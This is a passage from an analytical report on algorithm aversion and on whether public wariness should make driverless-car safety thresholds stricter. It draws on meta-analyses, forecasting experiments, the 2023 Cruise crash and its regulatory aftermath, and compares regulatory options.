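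The experiments on preference and on abandonment are compatible because they test people at different moments. Someone may prefer software until they see it fail, and then prefer a person.

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, are mostly about the Monday preference. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to humans. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time. The results varied so much that roughly a third of the underlying effects would be expected to favour AI.

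The full figures, in *Descriptive Statistics*, show how the gap depends on the setting.

| Kind of result | Average gap, in standard deviations (negative = AI less favoured) |
|---|---|
| Published before 2010 | −0.33 |
| Published 2010–2014 | −0.47 |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
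| Healthcare | −0.19 |
| Transport | −0.80 |

The gap for AI that performs better is too small to distinguish from zero. Transport has the largest average gap of any field in the analysis, but that average comes from only seven results and has a standard error of 0.36. This is some evidence that people are especially wary of machines that drive, but it is a poor basis for estimating how wary they are.

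The analysis also suggests that attitudes have softened. In results published from 2020 onwards, people's judgements of AI's competence were no longer negative on average, though their feelings and behaviour still were. The latest publication included is from 2023, so the analysis doesn't cover the much more capable systems people have used since.

*Not all AI is created equal* also argues that aversion shrinks in more realistic studies, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. The gap was somewhat smaller when participants had money at stake or when researchers measured behaviour, but neither difference was statistically clear. The 21 results from field settings were slightly more negative than the rest.

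The other meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan describes, covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task, such as predicting sales, does not require personal treatment. Driving needs little personal treatment, so by this finding people should prefer driverless cars once they believe the cars drive better than people do. Most Americans in YouGov's poll did not believe that yet, at least when a pedestrian was crossing the road.

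### Who is affected

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites evidence that experts in a task are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. If so, doctors may be harder to win over than patients after a diagnostic program makes a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues offer a possible reason. Their participants were more willing to bet on the model over another person's forecasts than over their own, so aversion may be strongest among people whose judgement the algorithm would replace.

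In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 45.1% and 44.4%, on tasks easy enough for them to check the answer by eye. The paper counts each rejection as algorithm aversion. But these rates don't show whether people treat AI advice more harshly than human advice, because people often ignore good advice from other people too.

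The evidence that people judge a machine's error more harshly is strongest for numerical forecasts whose errors they see for themselves, and it comes mostly from students and online workers. The evidence on crashes comes mainly from written stories. No study reviewed here followed people who used a robotaxi or a diagnostic program, saw it fail and had to decide whether to use it again.

### Why a machine's mistake may count for more

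High expectations probably explain some of the loss of trust. In one of Dietvorst's studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and a person to get 17. The model got 6 right and people got about 2. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 15, and those who had made forecasts themselves lowered their estimate for a person to about 8. Both estimates fell by about half, but the estimate for the model fell by more states, partly because it had started higher.

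This explanation works less well for crashes. Participants in Franklin's second experiment thought the automated car was more likely to make mistakes than the human driver, but blamed the car more. They answered after reading about several mistakes, which may have lowered their opinion of the car. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they don't expect machines to meet it.

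Trust seems to affect people's willingness to use a machine more than it affects how much they blame it. Lower trust helped explain why the students Liu and colleagues questioned accepted less risk from the self-driving taxi. In Franklin's experiment, people who trusted automated cars more blamed them slightly more, whereas they would have blamed them less if distrust caused the blame. Trust explained under 3% of the variation in blame. In his work on crashes, Liu instead suggests that automation provokes stronger negative emotions, such as anger, and that these increase blame.

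People may also think that a machine will repeat its mistake, as some of the Swedish women interviewed about breast screening did. This can be reasonable. Suppose a driver, human or machine, misreads a certain kind of roadworks once in 1,000 encounters and meets such roadworks ten times a year. One human driver would make the mistake about once a century, but a fleet of 4,000 self-driving cars with the same weakness would make it 40 times a year. Reacting more strongly to the car's mistake may therefore reflect a better understanding of the risk than treating the two mistakes as equal.

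But repetition doesn't justify Dietvorst's participants in choosing the worse forecaster. They could see how often each forecaster went wrong and by how much, and 83% of those who watched both saw the model do better. Choosing the worse one lowered their expected bonus.

### From one machine to others

A mistake by one system can damage the reputation of others. Americans' fear of self-driving cars rose after the deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles, although most people polled had presumably never ridden in either company's automated cars. They seem to have treated the deaths as evidence about self-driving cars in general. The polls cannot prove that the deaths caused the rise, and they include no comparison with deaths caused by human drivers.

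These crashes also show why it is useful to distinguish blame from trust. The vehicles had human drivers who were supposed to supervise them, and the experiments on shared control suggest that many people would blame those drivers. Even so, fear of the technology seems to have grown. A company could escape most of the blame for a crash and still lose customers, and a competitor whose cars were not involved could lose customers too.

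When software is updated, it also matters whether people carry their distrust of one version over to the next. If a faulty version causes a crash and the next version lacks the fault, a passenger who refuses to ride in a car running the new version is relying on outdated evidence. But the passenger may have reason to doubt the company that tested and released both versions.

### Showing people that an algorithm learns

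People may also judge a machine's error more harshly because it seems permanent, while a person's error seems temporary. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, with average ratings of 3.7 to 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant that the human was much better. If so, showing people a machine that improves should reduce the asymmetry.

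Berger and colleagues tested this with two more groups, whose adviser improved over the eight practice rounds, from an error of 12% in the first to 4.5% in the last. The other advisers' errors fluctuated around an average of 5.5% and also ended at 4.5%. The table shows how much weight people then gave the advice.

| What people had seen | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 58% | 75% |
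| Errors with no steady improvement | 64% | 40% |
| Steadily shrinking errors | 55% | 64% |

The software lost 35 points when it did not improve. When people saw it improve, it recovered 24 of those points, about two-thirds, and the difference between the software and the human expert was no longer statistically clear. People relied more on the improving software even though its average error, 6.3%, was higher.

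People gave the software extra credit for improving, but they did not do the same for a human expert who improved by the same amount, and may even have relied on the expert less. Good forecasting could explain the credit given to the software, because if errors have shrunk seven times in a row, the next one will probably be small. It would not explain why people treated the expert differently. That difference fits the idea that they already expected a person to learn and were surprised that the software could.

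In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies and found that people avoid algorithms partly because they believe algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Emphasising that an algorithm could learn made people more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people did a financial or healthcare task with money at stake. They used algorithms labelled "learning" more than those without the label.

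Labelling a system as able to learn is much easier than demonstrating that it learns, but the label is also easier to misuse. If a diagnostic program became less accurate after learning from mislabelled records, the label might still lead doctors to check its results less carefully.

### Would people forgive a death if the machine learned from it?

None of the learning experiments tested this. Participants in Berger's study risked part of a small bonus, and the researchers warn that their results do not show how people rely on an algorithm for highly consequential decisions. The healthcare tasks in the labelling studies are closer in subject, but those studies measured whether people would take an algorithm's advice, not how people would judge the algorithm after a patient died.

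The effect may not carry over to cars that learn. A forecaster can make up for a bad estimate with several good ones, and the person who chose the forecaster bears the consequences. A pedestrian killed by a car did not choose it and gains nothing from its later improvement. People might even blame a learning car more, because they think the company used the public road to train it. They could still be more willing to ride in the corrected version, because they would be judging the safety of the next journey rather than the past crash.

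Software on the road also improves less steadily than it did in the experiment, where it got better in every round. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed a fix. A parent who believed the cars had learned from the first incidents might trust the company less after the later ones than if it had promised nothing. Berger and colleagues suggest studying mistakes and temporary setbacks during learning, which their experiment did not include.

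## Should public attitudes change the threshold?

People want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Regulators have to decide whether this demand is a good reason for a stricter rule or rests on a mistake they should try to correct.

### Why a regulator might listen

A threshold sets how much harm the public has to put up with, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. They can estimate that a car will kill 4 people per billion kilometres, but they can't show that this rate is acceptable. In a democracy, officials who make such decisions are supposed to answer to the people who bear the risk.

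Some people exposed to the risk never agreed to bear it. Pedestrians can't opt out of encountering robotaxis the way passengers can decline to ride in them. The same fault may also be in every car in a fleet. After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise found a fault in all 950 of its driverless systems, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

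A practical argument for a stricter threshold is that a public backlash could end a programme that would have saved lives. Suppose a fleet would prevent 100 deaths a year, and a bad crash could lead to a five-year ban. If a stricter threshold delayed the launch by a year, 100 people would die whom the fleet would have saved, compared with 500 under a ban. The stricter threshold would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a ban by more than 20 percentage points, but nobody seems to have measured how much it lowers that chance. The history of Cruise, which people often cite as a warning, supports this argument less than one might expect.

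### What happened to Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her.

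The car stopped, but its software had wrongly registered a side impact. So it tried to pull out of traffic, although it was already in the outermost lane, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Exponent thought an attentive human would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The careful and competent driver standard would therefore excuse the collision but not the dragging, without having to be made stricter.

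By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. When staff briefed regulators, they tried to play a video that showed it, but connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Cruise disputed this. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

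In its order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit, California DMV (2023) cited the crash and Cruise's handling of it as separate grounds. The car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's silence about that movement made it harder for the department to judge the vehicles' safety. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also lists both unsafe performance and misrepresentation. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

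The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, blamed the suspension on "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" by Cruise's leaders. That probably understates the role of the crash. The firm's task was to examine what Cruise had told regulators, not whether the cars were safe, and it did not interview the regulators. The DMV's first ground for the suspension would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything. NHTSA was also investigating other reports of Cruise cars driving too close to pedestrians.

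Still, Cruise's handling of the crash made matters much worse. According to technology blogger Dan Luu's notes on the full investigation, safety and engineering staff asked about grounding the fleet the day after the crash, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Cruise had a software fix ready by 2 November. If it had grounded the fleet at once and described the dragging plainly, the DMV might have imposed a shorter pause. When Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, the DMV banned them only from freeways, though unlike the Cruise crash, those incidents hurt nobody.

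Cruise's handling of the incident also led to a criminal case. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

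The effect of public anger is harder to isolate. Hours before the suspension, Teamsters members and city leaders rallied outside Cruise's headquarters over delivery jobs and safety. San Francisco had already asked another state regulator to set safety requirements before allowing expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Some of the opposition therefore existed before the crash, and a lower crash rate would not address drivers' fears of losing their jobs.

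The programme also did not end at once. Cruise resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024 (Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024)). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December, citing the time and money needed and growing competition (ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024)). Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* adds that the market had proved "full of reputational pitfalls". The lost year presumably weakened Cruise against its competitors, but there is no way to tell how much each cause contributed. Meanwhile, Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and grew.

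A stricter limit on the crash rate would probably not have revealed the fault beforehand. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have a serious-injury crash about every 5 million miles, so a car could have this fault and still be twice as safe. Cruise's fleet had driven just over 5 million miles, which gave it between a 5% and a 39% chance of encountering the problem. At 4 million miles a week, which Waymo's fleet has driven, the problem would occur on average once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

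### The cost of deferring to a mistake

Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres and a driverless car would cause 4. A regulator who required the car to be four times as safe as human drivers would set the limit at 2.5 and reject it. If the cars would have replaced 10 billion kilometres of human driving a year, 60 more people would die each year because of that decision. Their families would blame the drivers involved and have no reason to think of the regulator. RAND's much larger estimates of the deaths caused by waiting follow from the same reasoning.

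Requiring a machine to be four times as safe as a human driver means treating one death it causes as equal to four deaths caused by people. Few would defend that ratio if asked directly. It is especially hard to defend if the demand comes from drivers who overrate their own skill or from people who have never seen the machine's record.

A regulator who defers to the public when it judges machines harshly would also have to defer when it judges them leniently. When a person and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, people mostly blame the person. But hardly anyone would conclude that regulators should therefore accept worse automation in such cars. A regulator who follows public judgement only when it is harsh must have some other reason for being strict, and it would be better to state it.

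This argument assumes that people will use the machine once it is approved. The Department for Transport's consultation cites a report by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that raising the standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. If a stricter rule persuaded many more people to ride, it could save lives despite delaying approval. But people who say in a survey that they would support safer cars may not give up their own cars to use them.

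### Risks people did not choose or do not understand

One way to separate well-founded objections from mistaken ones is to ask which would remain if people knew all the facts. In an early study of public attitudes to risk, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from various activities with their economic benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring similar benefits.

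Starr's method assumed that society accepts roughly the risks it lives with. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies. Most thought current risks were too high, as the Tianjin respondents later did about driving. But they had a double standard like the one Starr described. For the same benefit, they would tolerate more risk if the risk was voluntary, familiar, controllable and well understood.

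Starr's ratio is too crude to use as a rule. Dividing HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year by 1,000 gives 1 in 10 million, fairly close to the cap that Junietz and colleagues propose for passers-by. Ordinary traffic would exceed that limit. Even if only a tenth of the people killed on British roads were pedestrians, the yearly risk of being killed on foot would be about 1 in 440,000, more than 20 times the limit.

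Pedestrians don't choose to be exposed to robotaxis or to human drivers. If a robotaxi replaces a human-driven taxi and is less likely to hit them, their involuntary risk falls. Their lack of consent is a good reason to limit the risk to pedestrians separately, and to refuse to accept extra pedestrian deaths in exchange for fewer passenger deaths. But it does little to justify requiring machines to be several times safer than the human drivers pedestrians already face.

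Unfamiliarity is a better reason for caution, because an unfamiliar system may have dangers that nobody has found yet. Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), argued that a small accident in a poorly understood system can alarm people more than a large one in a familiar system, because they take it as a sign of what may follow. He used the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as an example. People who reacted this way to Cruise were partly right, since one injury revealed a fault in the whole fleet. An informed regulator could reasonably ask for more evidence about a new system than about an old one, even if the permitted rate were the same for both.

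Informed people could also care about faults that affect many cars at once. Two systems might each cause ten deaths a year on average, one through separate crashes and the other through a faulty update that kills 100 people in a day about once a decade. The second could overwhelm hospitals and take every car off the road at once. Staged releases and a limit on how many cars run an untried version would address this more directly than requiring a lower average death rate.

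In a University of York article, Simon Burton argues that makers should remove avoidable risks even if their cars are already safer than human drivers. His argument doesn't depend on ignorance either, but ALARP already covers it without a special multiple for machines.

Some fully informed people might still rather be killed by a human driver than by a machine, and it is hard to call that preference a factual error. But they should say how many additional deaths caused by human drivers they would accept in exchange, and the people at risk of those deaths should also have a say.

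### How existing rules deal with public concern

In the EU, the main concession to public attitudes is one sentence of voluntary guidance. Ciuffo and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, say that a manufacturer "may take into account" society's particularly low acceptance of crashes by automated vehicles, but they do not say how large the allowance should be. A manufacturer can ignore the suggestion, and an authority could not refuse approval for that reason alone. Leaving the decision to the manufacturer is also slightly odd, because the manufacturer has to pay for any extra safety.

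The British government has asked the public more directly, and has kept "careful and competent" driving as its proposed standard. When the previous government consulted on that standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence warned that too low a standard could reduce public acceptance, though one warned that human drivers might become aggressive around self-driving cars that were too cautious. The Department for Transport seems right to have treated public acceptance as one consideration among several in keeping the standard, but it did not estimate how many more people would use the cars under a stricter one.

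In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes the risk to an individual from "societal concerns", which arise when an accident could provoke a wider reaction and damage trust in the institutions meant to protect people. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 per year. At 50 deaths per accident, that limit works out to an average of one death per century. HSE has no such special limit for an accident that kills one person once a century, although the average number of deaths is the same.

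The same document allows dread to affect the value of preventing a death. HSE doubled the value for cancer deaths because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. If a regulator did the same for deaths caused by driverless cars, the cars would have to be twice as safe as human drivers to break even. That is much lower than the multiple found in Tianjin, and the regulator would at least have to defend the figure openly.

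HSE's limit for large accidents would need to be adapted somewhat for software. If a faulty update caused 50 fatal crashes in different cities on one morning, they might not count as a single accident, although the public would surely treat them as one. A regulator of driverless cars could define an accident by its cause instead of its location.

### A stricter number, better checks or a limit that tightens

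A regulator that takes public concern seriously has at least three options. It could set a stricter threshold from the start, keep the ordinary threshold and add independent checks and published data, or start with the ordinary threshold and tighten it as the system learns.

To compare the possible harm from each limit, suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres and approved cars would replace 5 billion kilometres of human driving a year. The first version of the cars causes 6 deaths per billion kilometres. The ordinary limit is 10 deaths per billion kilometres, the stricter limit is 2.5, and the tightening limit falls over six years from 10 to 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2.5.

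| Deaths prevented over six years | Ordinary limit with independent checks | Stricter limit from the start | Tightening limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars' rate falls by 1 each year, from 6 to 1 | 195 | 85 | 195 |
| The cars' rate stays at 6 | 120 | 0 | 60 |

In the first row, the cars are assumed to improve equally fast in testing and in service, which favours the stricter limit. Even so, the stricter limit would prevent as many deaths as the ordinary limit only if it led people to use the cars about 2.3 times as much. It is easy to explain, though, and gives some protection if the maker's estimates are too optimistic.

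The tightening limit has no downside in the first row, but in the second it removes cars that are still 40% safer than human drivers. The table leaves out the limit's main benefit, which is that a maker that expects to lose its approval in year four has a strong reason to keep improving. The regulator could soften the penalty by stopping the fleet from growing instead of withdrawing it, but that would also put less pressure on makers.

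A limit that tightens over time also seems to conflict with the argument from unfamiliarity. If people are right to be cautious because the system is new, the rule should be strictest at the beginning and relax later. The regulator could reconcile the two ideas by separating the permitted rate from the evidence required. It could lower the permitted rate over time while demanding a large margin for uncertainty at first and reducing that margin as evidence accumulates.

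Independent checks come closest to what people in the British workshops asked for. When the Department for Transport asked 84 participants which single kind of information they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants distrusted information directly from the manufacturers. Some said they might not read all the data, but would trust the system more if the data were available.

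Such checks would also have addressed Cruise's worst failure. The full video was ready less than five hours after the crash, but the DMV waited ten more days for it. If a rule required recordings of serious crashes to go to the regulator automatically, the regulator would not depend on what a company chose to mention in a meeting. This would place moderate demands on the regulator, which would need staff who can interpret the recordings and would have to protect the privacy of injured people and some commercial secrets. Cruise published Exponent's report with much of the technical detail removed. Auditors can also miss rare faults, so a limit is still needed alongside the checks.

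On present evidence, the best starting point seems to be the ordinary number with independent checks, adding a tightening limit once there is some record of how fast the cars improve. Better evidence could change that. A city could offer the same robotaxi service in similar districts, announce an independent audit in some and only the company's own figures in the others, and count the riders in each. If audits hardly affected ridership but a lower crash rate raised it sharply, the case for a stricter number would be stronger. Researchers could also compare how regulators and the public responded to similarly severe crashes when companies disclosed them fully and when they did not. For the tightening limit, the most useful evidence would be several years of safety results from more than one maker, including any whose cars had stopped improving.
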